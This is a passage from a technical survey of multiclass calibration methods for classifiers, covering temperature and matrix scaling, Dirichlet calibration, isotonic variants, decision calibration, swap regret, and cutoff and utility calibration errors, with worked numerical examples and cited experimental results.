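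Neural-network code usually divides the logits by T, which has the same effect because logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant that is the same for every option. *Beyond temperature scaling* proves that temperature scaling also works on probabilities, and applies it to random forests, decision trees and nine other kinds of classifier. This contradicts the statement in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) that temperature scaling does not work for random forests, which have no logits. The only difficulty is a probability of exactly zero, which the analyst must first replace with a small positive number.

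### From one number to a full matrix

Temperature scaling is the smallest member of a family of maps:

$$q = \text{softmax}(W \log p + b)$$

Here W is a K-by-K matrix, b is a list of K shifts, and the logarithm applies to each probability separately. The members differ in which entries of W and b the analyst may fit.

| Map | Entries to fit | Free parameters | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
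| Temperature | one number, repeated along the diagonal of W | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature with shifts | the same, and b | K | 10 | 100 |
| Vector scaling | the whole diagonal of W, and b | 2K − 1 | 19 | 199 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | all of W, and b | K² − 1 | 99 | 9,999 |

Papers usually count K² + K parameters for the full matrix, or 10,100 for a hundred options. Some of these are redundant, because adding the same number to every input of the softmax does not change its output.

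Vector and matrix scaling usually start from the logits, while Dirichlet calibration starts from log p. The logits also contain a common level, which the softmax discards. The recalibrated probabilities depend only on log-ratios if every row of W has the same sum, as in temperature scaling. Otherwise, adding 1 to every logit changes the recalibrated probabilities even though it leaves the original ones unchanged.

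Dirichlet calibration is named after the distribution used to derive it. Suppose the model's prediction vectors for billing messages follow one Dirichlet distribution, those for password messages another, and so on. The logarithm of each Dirichlet density is a weighted sum of the log p_k plus a constant. Bayes' rule adds the logarithm of each option's overall share. Exponentiating the results and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the softmax formula above. The map can still fit well when the predictions don't follow Dirichlet distributions.

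### What each map can repair

Suppose the true shares of billing, password and fraud are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A temperature of 2 corrects a prediction of (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). No temperature corrects (0.66, 0.33, 0.01), because its ratio of billing to password is already right and any temperature other than 1 would change it. Adding log 11 to the log-probability of fraud and renormalizing does correct this prediction. A matrix can also correct it by leaving the ratio of billing to password unchanged and multiplying the isometric log-ratio coordinate that compares fraud with the other two by 0.38.

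The shift and the matrix give the same result for that message but different results elsewhere. When the model predicts (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), the shift raises the probability of fraud from 0.70 to 0.96, and the matrix lowers it to 0.46. To choose between them, the bank needs labelled messages with a high predicted probability of fraud, which may be scarce.

Updating the prior is also a shift. If fraud becomes three times as common relative to the other subjects, the bank adds log 3 to fraud's score. Unlike a temperature, a shift can change the top option. For example, it can correct the model that always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true shares are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). That model always chooses the first option, although the second is the most likely.

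The off-diagonal entries of W let one option's probability affect another's score. For a network that reads house numbers from photographs, the matrix fitted in *Beyond temperature scaling* raises the probability of 2 when the network gives 8 a high probability. This removed 26 confusions between the two digits.

Analysts usually fit these maps by minimising log loss. Let y_ik be 1 if option k is true in case i and 0 otherwise. If the analyst fits b without a penalty, the minimum satisfies, for every option k,

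$$\sum_i (y_{ik} - q_{ik}) = 0$$

Each option's average probability then equals its observed share in the fitting data, so fraud can no longer have an average prediction of 10 percent and a true share of 30. Fitting all of W adds a condition for every pair of options k and j:

$$\sum_i (y_{ik} - q_{ik}) \log p_{ij} = 0$$

The errors on option k are then uncorrelated with the log-probability of option j. Temperature scaling satisfies only the sum of these equations over the pairs with j = k, and errors on different options can cancel in that sum.

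Even the full matrix cannot correct the six cases that passed every classwise check, because their errors change sign between neighbouring vectors and no single W and b can match those changes.

### Temperature can reverse which case is less certain

With two options, temperature scaling preserves the order of cases by confidence, because confidence depends only on the absolute value of a single log-ratio and dividing every log-ratio by the same temperature T keeps the larger ones larger. With three or more options, temperature scaling can reverse the order of two cases.

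| Case | Prediction | Confidence before | Confidence after T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6200, 0.3796, 0.0002, 0.0002) | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| B | (0.750, 0.087, 0.087, 0.076) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The reason is that confidence depends on the sum of the other options' ratios to the top one:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} (p_k / p_{\text{top}})^{1/T}}$$

Case A has one strong rival, whose ratio rises from 0.61 to 0.78 when the temperature T goes from 1 to 2. Case B has three weak rivals, each with a ratio of about 0.11. The same change in T takes the square root of each ratio, which roughly triples these three. Their sum rises from 0.33 to 1.00, while the sum for case A rises only from 0.61 to 0.82. Case B's sum overtakes case A's at a temperature of about 1.58.

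Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change the model's answers, but it can change which cases the model should abstain on or defer. If a clerk has time for only one of these two messages, the bank would send A based on the raw confidences but B based on the recalibrated ones. If the model's log-ratios really are twice as long as they should be, the model is more likely to be wrong about B. But any threshold on raw confidence that selects B also selects A. With only two options, the bank could choose a different threshold instead of using temperature scaling.

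### Linear log-odds and a test of calibration

Vennos and colleagues stretch and shift each additive log-ratio separately. With option K as the reference,

$$\log\frac{q_j}{q_K} = \log \delta_j + \gamma_j \log\frac{p_j}{p_K}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, K-1$$

This has 2(K − 1) parameters. If all the γ_j are equal, it is temperature scaling with shifts. If they differ, the result depends on which option is the reference, though the effect was very small in their data.

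When every δ_j and γ_j equals 1, the map changes nothing. This suggests a likelihood-ratio test. Let ℓ be the log-likelihood, the sum over all cases of the logarithm of the probability given to the true option. The test statistic is

$$\lambda = 2\,\bigl[\ell(\hat\delta, \hat\gamma) - \ell(1, 1)\bigr]$$

where the hats mark the fitted values. For a calibrated model and a large sample, it follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(K − 1) degrees of freedom. With ten options it exceeds 28.9 only 5 percent of the time.

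Vennos and colleagues tried this on a VGG image classifier and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They fitted each recalibration map on 8,000 images and tested it on the other 2,000.

| Recalibration | ECE | p-value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | below 0.001 |
| Temperature | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Vector scaling | 0.020 | 0.142 |
| Linear log-odds | 0.021 | 0.133 |
| Binning | 0.025 | 0.337 |

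ECE gives no reason to prefer vector scaling or linear log-odds to a single temperature, but the test rejects temperature scaling. The fitted values suggest why. The γ_j lie between 0.62 and 0.73, which corresponds to temperatures between 1.4 and 1.6, so a common temperature is roughly right. The δ_j vary more. The map multiplies the odds of dog against truck by 3.1 and those of cat against truck by 2.0, which a temperature can't do.

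The test checks for the same shifts and stretches that linear log-odds recalibration corrects, so it favours that map and the similar vector scaling. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear evidence of such errors in 2,000 images, so it doesn't establish canonical calibration.

Their second example is a random forest that sorts people into seven weight categories. Linear log-odds, fitted on 396 people, lowered the ECE on another 132 from 0.127 to 0.073, while binning lowered it to 0.083. The γ_j were between 1.7 and 4.7, so this forest had been underconfident. The result is weak evidence for the method, because the ECE used 12 bins with an average of 11 people each, and Vennos and colleagues left temperature scaling out of the comparison because they believed it needs logits.

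### When extra parameters pay

Every additional parameter fits some of the noise in the data. By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting m unnecessary parameters on n cases adds about m/(2n) to the log loss on new cases. With 5,000 cases, this is 0.0001 for a temperature, 0.01 for a full matrix with ten options and 0.02 for vector scaling with a hundred. For a full matrix with a hundred options, the formula gives 1.0. The approximation is no longer reliable there, but the added loss is clearly too large unless the parameters are constrained in some way. A map that would lower log loss by 0.01 with ideal parameters needs about 50 cases per parameter just to offset the loss added by fitting, or roughly 500,000 cases for that matrix.

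*Beyond temperature scaling* compares two penalties. An ordinary L2 penalty shrinks all the parameters towards zero, while ODIR shrinks only the off-diagonal entries of W and the shifts. The study covers fourteen networks, most of them with 5,000 held-out images for fitting. The table gives classwise error for two of the architectures, a wide ResNet and the much older and smaller LeNet. These figures must be sums over the options, since an average over a hundred options could not exceed 0.02.

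| Network and data | No recalibration | Temperature | Dirichlet, L2 penalty | Matrix, ODIR penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.420 | 0.186 | 0.333 | 0.180 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.473 | 0.385 | 0.219 | 0.214 |

On CIFAR-100, the matrix with the L2 penalty clearly overfits for the wide ResNet. Its classwise error is much higher than that of a single temperature, and its log loss is also higher, at 1.087 compared with 0.945. The ODIR penalty prevents this, but the matrix then improves only slightly on temperature scaling, with a log loss of 0.933. LeNet's errors, however, vary so much between options that even a poorly restrained matrix is far better than a temperature.

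On the fourteen networks, the matrix with the ODIR penalty had a lower classwise error than temperature scaling in ten cases and a lower log loss in eleven. On six networks, the penalty shrank the off-diagonal entries almost to zero. On the other eight, setting those entries to zero raised the log loss, so some of the interactions between options were real. The advantage was clearer for classical classifiers on 21 smaller datasets. Among nine methods, including no recalibration, Dirichlet calibration with an L2 penalty had an average rank of 2.7 for log loss, compared with 4.4 for vector scaling and 5.7 for temperature scaling.

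Arad and Rosset compared eight methods, again including no recalibration, on 75 models and seven datasets. The methods' average ranks for classwise error, where 1 is best, depend on the number of options.

| Data | Options | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | 20 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| R52 news stories | 52 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
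| CIFAR-100 images | 100 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Food-101 images | 101 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet images | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

The seventh dataset, Yelp reviews, has many examples of each option. On it, matrix scaling ranked 2.1 and temperature scaling 6.4. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and they also depend on the measure used. On 20 Newsgroups, temperature scaling did better than matrix scaling on log loss, with ranks of 3.3 and 5.3.

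The case for richer maps is much weaker for canonical calibration. Huang and colleagues ran fifteen recalibration tasks with 10 to 1,000 options and used the ODIR penalty for matrix scaling. The table shows the average error as a fraction of the error before recalibration. The canonical measures are the kernel estimates of Popordanoska and colleagues and of Widmann and colleagues.

| Measure | Temperature | Vector | Dirichlet | Matrix |
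|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classwise error | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Canonical, Popordanoska | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.38 |
| Canonical, Widmann | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

Dirichlet calibration gives slightly lower classwise calibration error than temperature scaling. But no map more flexible than temperature scaling clearly improves either measure of canonical calibration, and matrix scaling makes both measures worse on average. These estimates are unreliable when there are hundreds of options.

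With ten or twenty options and several thousand held-out cases, a full matrix is worth trying if classwise errors matter. With fifty or more options, the matrix needs a penalty like ODIR and may still bring almost no improvement, so it is safer to use a temperature, perhaps with shifts for the few options that matter most.

### Bending the curve instead of adding a matrix

Temperature scaling raises every probability to the same power and rescales. Arad and Rosset replace the power with any nondecreasing function g, fitted as a series of steps:

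$$q_k = \frac{g(p_k)}{g(p_1) + \dots + g(p_K)}$$

This form of isotonic regression, called NA-FIR, chooses g to minimise the log loss of the rescaled probabilities. It can correct a model that is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.3, which a temperature can't. But since g is the same for all options, NA-FIR can't apply a correction only to fraud.

NA-FIR had the best average rank for log loss on five of the seven datasets. Temperature scaling did best on Food-101 and matrix scaling on Yelp. NA-FIR took about 15 minutes on ImageNet, while temperature scaling took seconds.

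Arad and Rosset's other method, SCIR, sorts each prediction vector and recalibrates the running totals: the top option, the top two together, and so on. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the individual probabilities. SCIR had the lowest ECE for every CIFAR-10 model and for 85 percent of the CIFAR-100 models, but it ranked between 4.4 and 6.0 for log loss on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Arad and Rosset attribute the log-loss results to near-zero probabilities, which arise when neighbouring totals are almost equal. Someone who only needs the confidence might accept these near-zero values, but they would be dangerous where missing a rare option could do serious harm.

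Huang and colleagues change the loss used to train the recalibration map, which preserves the order of the options. They call a model h-calibrated if its predicted probability for every event is within h of the true probability given the features of the case. In training, they sort the probabilities of all options in all cases into one list and slide a window of 200 entries along it. In each window, the loss penalises the gap between the average probability and the share of entries whose option was correct.

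Averaged over seventeen measures, the method left 25 percent of the original error, compared with 53 percent for temperature scaling and 44 percent for the next-best method. It did best on average on every measure, including the classwise and canonical ones. When Huang and colleagues trained the same maps on log loss or the Brier score instead, the results were worse on all seventeen.

There are two reasons to doubt that this amounts to canonical calibration. First, the sorted list ignores which option each probability belongs to. Second, errors can cancel within the windows, so the model that always had confidence 0.6 but was right for 20 percent of one group of patients and all of the other would have almost no training loss.

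Huang and colleagues also selected one map for confidence calibration, another for classwise and canonical calibration, and a third for log loss, but a user has to choose one. On ImageNet, where the thousand categories are equally common, a map that pushed every prediction towards 1/1000 would score almost perfectly on the classwise and canonical measures while making the predictions useless. The log loss results can't rule this out because they come from a different map.

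### Training on log-ratios from the start

Williams, Tetali and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification*, use isometric log-ratios to build a classifier instead of recalibrating one. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. When the targets are numbers with normally distributed noise, it gives exact predictions through matrix algebra, but class labels are not numbers of this kind. Each label corresponds to a corner of the simplex, where log-ratios are infinite, so Williams and colleagues move it slightly inwards:

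$$\mu^{(k)} = \lambda\, e_k + (1 - \lambda)\,\tfrac{1}{K}(1, \dots, 1)$$

Here e_k is the vector with a 1 for option k and 0 elsewhere. With three options and λ = 0.99, the target for the first option is about (0.993, 0.003, 0.003). The isometric log-ratios of these targets are finite, and the classifier fits K − 1 functions to them.

This averages outcomes after taking logarithms, which distorts frequencies. Suppose the true shares in some region are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and there is plenty of data. The fitted functions then approach the average of the log-ratio targets, which converts back to probabilities of (0.64, 0.24, 0.12) for λ = 0.9, (0.81, 0.15, 0.05) for λ = 0.99 and (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) for λ = 0.9999. The choice of λ can therefore create overconfidence by itself. This fits an experiment by Williams and colleagues with three overlapping groups, in which λ = 0.9 gave the most stable calibration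 and higher values tended to produce overconfident predictions on ambiguous cases. On real data, they choose λ using a validation set.

Williams and colleagues compared the method with other Gaussian-process classifiers on ten public datasets. The best of these, which is based on Dirichlet distributions, performed about equally well. On a dataset of six kinds of glass, both had an ECE of 0.13, but the log-ratio method had a lower log loss (0.82 versus 0.90). Two other methods had ECEs of 0.26 and 0.42. On synthetic data, the log-ratio method was better calibrated than the Dirichlet-based one with 4 to 32 options but worse with more than 64. Williams and colleagues call the improvement over the Dirichlet-based method small.

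Four of the ten datasets have only two options, and on the others ECE measures only how well calibrated the top option's probability is. The comparison doesn't include a temperature-scaled neural network. The results support the method as a convenient way to train a Gaussian process, but they give no evidence that log-ratio targets make the probabilities of lower-ranked options more accurate.

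## Calibration defined by the decision it serves

A bank that acts on its model's probabilities mainly cares about the errors in them that cost it money. Suppose the model gives a message probabilities of 0.6 for billing, 0.3 for a password problem and 0.1 for fraud, but the true shares among such messages are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The bank loses 10 from a missed fraud report, 1 from a missed password problem and 2 from abstaining. It expects to lose 1.3 per message by answering "billing", which is less than it would lose by abstaining, so it lets the model answer and loses 3.1 on average. If every mistake cost 1, the expected and actual losses would both be 0.4, and the same probabilities would be reliable for that decision.

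### Predicted loss and incurred loss

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this comparison into a definition. A user has a list of actions and a loss ℓ(y, a) for taking action a when option y is true. A decision rule δ chooses an action from the prediction vector alone. The best-response rule for ℓ, written δ_ℓ, chooses the action with the lowest expected loss according to the prediction. A model is decision calibrated for a family of losses if, for every loss ℓ in the family and every best-response rule δ that comes from a loss in the family with the same actions,

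$$E\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y},\, \delta(f(X)))\bigr] = E\bigl[\ell(Y,\, \delta(f(X)))\bigr]$$

Here Ŷ is a hypothetical outcome drawn from the model's prediction, and Y is the real outcome. The user can compute the left side without labels, but computing the right side requires the real outcomes, which a hospital may never learn for some of its patients.

The definition gives the user two guarantees. One is an accurate loss estimate: the loss that the user expects from their best-response rule is the loss they incur. The other is "no regret": no other rule δ′ from the family would have done better. The proof is one line:

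$$\text{true loss of } \delta_\ell = \text{predicted loss of } \delta_\ell \;\le\; \text{predicted loss of } \delta' = \text{true loss of } \delta'$$

The equalities hold because the model is decision calibrated, and the inequality holds because δ_ℓ minimises the predicted loss.

### The losses behind each kind of calibration

Zhao and colleagues prove that three familiar kinds of calibration are each equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of losses.

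| Calibration | What the user can do | Losses in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | name an option, or say "I don't know" | 0 if right, 1 if wrong, β for "I don't know", for every β from 0 to 1 |
| Classwise | for one option k, bet that it is true, bet that it is false, or refuse | β₁ for a wrong "true", β₂ for a wrong "false", 1 for refusing, for every k, β₁ and β₂ |
| Canonical | anything | all losses |

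The proof for confidence calibration is short. If "I don't know" costs β, the best response is to name the top option when the confidence h(X) exceeds 1 − β. Refusing costs β whatever the truth is, so the incurred loss can differ from the predicted loss only when the user answers. The difference is

$$E\bigl[(h(X) - \mathbf{1}\{Y = c(X)\})\;\mathbf{1}\{h(X) > 1-\beta\}\bigr]$$

where **1**{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If the difference is zero for every β, it is also zero in every narrow band of confidence, because a band is what lies between two thresholds. That is confidence calibration.

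For canonical calibration, the proof uses a user who announces a whole probability vector and is scored by log loss. This user's best response is to repeat the model's prediction. Each predicted vector therefore leads to a different action, so a suitable loss can check each vector separately.

Confidence calibration is therefore enough for a bank to know what loss to expect if it counts all mistakes equally and loses a fixed amount when it abstains. A bank that loses ten times as much from a missed fraud report as from a missed password problem is outside that family, and its loss was 3.1 instead of the 1.3 it expected.

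### What the guarantees leave out

"No regret" means only that no other rule in the same family would do better. Suppose a model always predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) when the true shares are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The model is confidence calibrated, so a user who can answer or say "I don't know" has no regret, even though always answering "password", the second option, would be right 50% of the time instead of 40%. No loss in the family produces that rule, because every best response either names the model's top option or refuses to answer.

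The guarantees are also averages over all cases. Zhao and colleagues describe them as a promise from the model's supplier to the hospital, and warn against reading them as promises to individual patients. The decision rules they consider use only the prediction vector, so a hospital that also decides by age could still underestimate its losses for one age group. Preventing that requires calibration within each group, known as multicalibration.

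### A few actions instead of every vector

Most users choose among a handful of actions. The expected loss of an action is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities, so the boundary between the vectors where one action is best and those where another is best is flat. With K actions, a best-response rule divides the simplex into at most K flat-sided regions. Zhao and colleagues show that a model is decision calibrated for all losses with K actions, up to a tolerance ε, exactly when

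$$\sup_{\delta}\; \sum_{a=1}^{K} \bigl\lVert\, E\bigl[(f(X) - Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\delta(f(X)) = a\}\bigr] \,\bigr\rVert_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

In words, the average prediction must be close to the true shares within every region, however the boundaries run.

A choice between two actions is enough to reveal miscalibration in the six-case model that passed the top-label and classwise checks. Suppose a user can take either a sure 0.53 or a gamble that pays 1 if the first option is true, 0.1 if the second is true and nothing if the third is. According to the predictions, the gamble is worth more than 0.53 in cases 1, 2 and 3, and less in the other three. The user takes the gamble in the first three cases, expecting 0.563 on average, but receives an average of 0.523. In the other three, the user takes the sure 0.53, while the gamble would have paid 0.537 on average. Making the opposite choice every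 time would have earned the user more, but only by an average of 0.007 per case.

Canonical calibration is hard to achieve because it has to work for every possible user at once. If the loss is known, a model that is decision calibrated for K actions can easily be made canonically calibrated. Zhao and colleagues replace each prediction with the average of all predictions that lead to the same action. This leaves at most K different vectors, and the new predictions are canonically calibrated and lead to the same actions as before.

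In the bound of Zhao and colleagues, the number of labelled cases needed for the K-action check grows with the square of the number of options and the cube of the number of actions, rather than exponentially with the number of options. Their recalibration method finds the division with the largest error, adds the average error in each region to every prediction there, and repeats. It stops after at most a constant times K/ε² rounds, and the Brier score gets no worse, apart from sampling error.

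A 2021 experiment used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven categories, and a network that was about 90 percent accurate. A hypothetical hospital chose whether to treat each lesion, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for treating a harmless one. Before recalibration, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss calculated from the network's predictions. After recalibration, the two almost matched.

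Zhao and colleagues also drew 500 random loss tables with three actions. In about five rounds, their method reduced both the average and the largest gap between predicted and true loss by more than Dirichlet calibration did. Decisions improved only slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 40,000 images for recalibration, the benefit shrank as the number of categories rose to a thousand, but Dirichlet calibration deteriorated much faster. All the methods started from temperature-scaled predictions, so these gains are beyond what temperature scaling achieves. The gains were also measured on losses drawn from a normal distribution, which rarely include anything like a missed fraud report with a loss ten times as large as that of other mistakes.

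### The search for the worst-served user

Zhao and colleagues bounded the number of cases their check needs, but not its computing time. The check has to search over all flat-sided divisions of the simplex. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of options, even when the user has only two actions to choose from. The error for some two-action user can be close to a third without any polynomial-time algorithm reliably finding evidence of even a small part of it.

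The proof by Gopalan and colleagues turns a hard learning problem into a calibration check. In the learning problem, each case is a point labeled +1 or −1, and the question is whether any flat boundary predicts the labels better than chance. The proof maps each point to a prediction vector that gives each of two options a probability of at least one third. To get the true probabilities, one third is moved from the second option to the first when the label is +1, and from the first to the second when it is −1. If a user's losses reveal these errors, the user must be acting on a boundary that predicts the labels, so a fast way to find such a user would also solve the learning problem quickly.

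Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundaries with gradual ones and searched by gradient descent, which works in their experiments but isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. Projected smooth calibration gives up sharp boundaries altogether. The difficulty of finding the worst case matters to a supplier that wants to make guarantees to users whose losses it doesn't know. It doesn't affect a bank that knows its own losses, because the bank only has to compare two averages on labelled messages.

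Another extension covers outcomes that are quantities, such as investment returns. When the outcome is one of a list of options, every expected loss is a weighted sum of their probabilities. But a predicted average return isn't enough to work out the expected loss for an investor who fears large losses more than proportionally. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, describe the outcome by m features, chosen so that the loss is a weighted sum of them. Often m has to be very large or even infinite. If users always take the action that looks best, any test of decision calibration needs a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m.

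Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that users respond smoothly, which economists call quantal response:

$$P(\text{action } a) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\hat\ell(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,\hat\ell(a')}}$$

Here ℓ̂(a) is the predicted loss of action a. If answering has a predicted loss of 1.3 and abstaining one of 2, the user answers 67 percent of the time with β = 1 and 99.9 percent of the time with β = 10. When the user chooses this way, the number of cases needed to test and recalibrate doesn't depend on m, and the result extends to classification with infinitely many options. The drawback is that the user must sometimes take the action with the higher predicted loss. The method still needs a subroutine that finds the worst loss, and Tang and colleagues guarantee polynomial time only if one is available.

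### Regret from swapping actions

Economists and computer scientists have a stricter idea of regret that doesn't compare the user with other people's rules. Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, explain it with a commuter who looks back at all the days on which she took route A and asks whether route B would have been faster on those same days. Swap regret is the most she could have gained by replacing each action with another one throughout. If a(X) is the action taken and U the payoff, it is

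$$\text{SR} = \max_{\sigma}\; E\bigl[\,U(\sigma(a(X)), Y) - U(a(X), Y)\,\bigr]$$

where σ assigns a replacement to every action. The gambler in the six-case example has a swap regret of 0.007, from swapping both actions.

Swap regret is small if the forecasts are right on average within each region, meaning each set of forecasts that share a best action. On the days when the commuter took route A, the forecasts favoured A. If the average outcome on those days was close to the average forecast, A can't have been much worse than B. Errors add up across regions, so bounds on swap regret can grow with the number of actions. Forecasters can avoid this growth for yes-or-no outcomes. Rivkin and colleagues show that avoiding it with more than two possible outcomes would imply a breakthrough in sequential calibrated forecasting, so the growth is probably unavoidable in that case.

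A yes-or-no forecast is calibrated exactly when every user who takes it at face value has zero swap regret. Calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret over all users with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it lies between ECE² and 2 × ECE. An exact ECE of 0.05 therefore means some such user loses at least 0.0025 and no such user loses more than 0.10.

### Measures that a sample can check and a user can rely on

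A low ECE limits the harm to users, but no finite sample gives a reliable estimate of ECE without further assumptions. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) look for a measure that can be estimated from a sample ("testable") and that limits the harm from acting on the forecasts when it is low ("actionable"). Like Zhao's group, they study forecasts that someone else will act on, but they consider only yes-or-no events.

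The distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster is testable but not actionable. In an example from Rossellini and colleagues, an event happens in 75 percent of cases. A forecaster gives it a probability just below 0.75 whenever it will happen and just above 0.75 whenever it won't. Changing every forecast slightly, to exactly 0.75, would make the forecaster calibrated, so the distance is almost zero. But a user who acts on the event when the forecast is at least 0.75 will act only when the event won't happen.

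Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{Cutoff}}(f) = \sup_{\text{intervals } I} \bigl|\,E[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}]\,\bigr|$$

The cutoff error is the error on the worst interval of forecasts, weighted by how common such forecasts are. In the example it is about 0.19. The measure focuses on cutoffs because a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73 percent risk from a 74 percent one, but does need to know whether a patient is above the threshold for treatment. Someone who acts above a threshold can provably gain at most twice the cutoff error by first passing the forecasts through any monotone map.

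Recalibrating a model doesn't automatically provide this guarantee. Isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing series of steps, keeps the cutoff error small given enough data. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, can leave a large cutoff error however much data there is. For two options, temperature scaling with a shift is a form of Platt scaling, so working in log-ratios doesn't by itself ensure a small cutoff error.

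Rossellini and colleagues defend comparing only against monotone maps by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that the restriction is arbitrary and can hide errors, such as systematic overconfidence. Overconfidence is a poor example, because temperature scaling corrects ordinary overconfidence in a yes-or-no forecast and is monotone. Their experiments are better evidence, because they show that the cutoff error stops tracking swap regret when the best correction isn't monotone. A user with few actions is safer, because swap regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the cutoff error.

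Bairaktari and colleagues also show why no measure can cover every swap if users take forecasts at face value. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, every forecast is different, so a user with hindsight could replace each response with the one that fits the outcome and gain at least 1/9 per case under squared loss. A measure that limits swap regret must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

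One solution is for the user to round the forecast to a coarse grid, so that many cases share the same value, and then act on the rounded forecast. This user's full swap regret is at most four times the new measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss. The measure's definition sets the grid by balancing the rounding error against the calibration error found on the grid.

With T cases, the new measure's sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, compared with 1/T^(1/3) for binned ECE. At 10,000 cases, these rates are 0.01 and about 0.05. But the new measure's rate also includes a logarithmic factor, which is about 9 at that size, so its theoretical advantage may not appear until samples are much larger. In the experiments, the new measure had the smallest estimation variance in most settings. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and proves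 that it also has both properties.

### Utility calibration

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, carry the interval idea over to many options. A prediction vector has no natural intervals, but the payoff that a user expects from it is a single number. Let u(f(X), Y) be the user's payoff, between −1 and 1, after acting on the prediction f(X) when the true option is Y. The expected payoff according to the model is

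$$v_u(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(X)\; u(f(X), k)$$

and the utility calibration error is

$$\text{UC}(f, u) = \sup_{I}\; \bigl|\,E\bigl[(u(f(X), Y) - v_u(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{v_u(X) \in I\}\bigr]\,\bigr|$$

where I runs over all intervals of expected payoff.

Dividing the bank's losses by 10 and changing the sign puts them on this scale. Half of the bank's messages get predicted probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with an expected payoff of −0.13 for answering and a true payoff of −0.31. The other half get (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) when the true shares are (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), so the expected payoff is −0.012 and the true payoff is −0.037. The worst interval contains both groups, so the error is the average gap between expected and true payoffs, (0.18 + 0.025) / 2, or about 0.10.

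An analyst can find the worst interval without bins by sorting the labelled cases by expected payoff and keeping a running total of the gaps between received and expected payoff (received minus expected). The sum over any interval is the difference between two running totals, so the worst interval lies between the highest and the lowest. If the gaps for five sorted cases are +0.1, −0.3, −0.2, +0.4 and −0.1, the running totals, starting from zero, are 0, 0.1, −0.2, −0.4, 0 and −0.1. Their range is 0.5, and dividing by five gives an error of 0.1, which comes from the second and third cases. For one utility, the sampling error with n labelled cases shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whatever the number of options.

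Errors that cancel within a fixed bin still count toward the worst-interval error. In an example from Hegazy and colleagues, half of the predictions have confidence 0.45 and are right 5 percent of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.55 and are right 95 percent of the time. A bin from 1/3 to 2/3 contains both halves, so its measured error is zero, but the worst-interval error is at least 0.2.

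The bound of Rossellini and colleagues also applies here. Suppose the user accepts the model's answer when its expected payoff is at least t, and otherwise takes a fallback worth t. No monotone adjustment of the expected payoffs can improve this choice by more than 2 × UC. The bank's fallback is to abstain, which is worth −0.2. Correcting the expected payoffs would make the bank abstain on the first half of its messages and gain 0.055 per message overall, well within the bound of about 0.20.

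Utility calibration guarantees less than decision calibration because, as Hegazy and colleagues say, it aims for reliable payoff estimates and doesn't try to ensure the best decision. For example, the model that always gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has no utility calibration error for a user who is paid 1 for a right answer. The user expects 0.4 and receives 0.4 on average, though answering "password" would pay 0.5.

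A supplier whose model has many users can require a small error for every utility in a family. In the linear family, each true option has a fixed payoff, as when each disease has a fixed cost of treatment. If cat and dog each have a payoff of 1 and every other option has a payoff of 0, the expected payoff is the probability that the true option is cat or dog, and the cat-or-dog model has an error of 0.05. In the rank family, the payoff depends on how high the model ranked the true option, which suits search results. For example, a top-K utility is 1 if the true option is among the K options the model considers most likely, and 0 otherwise.

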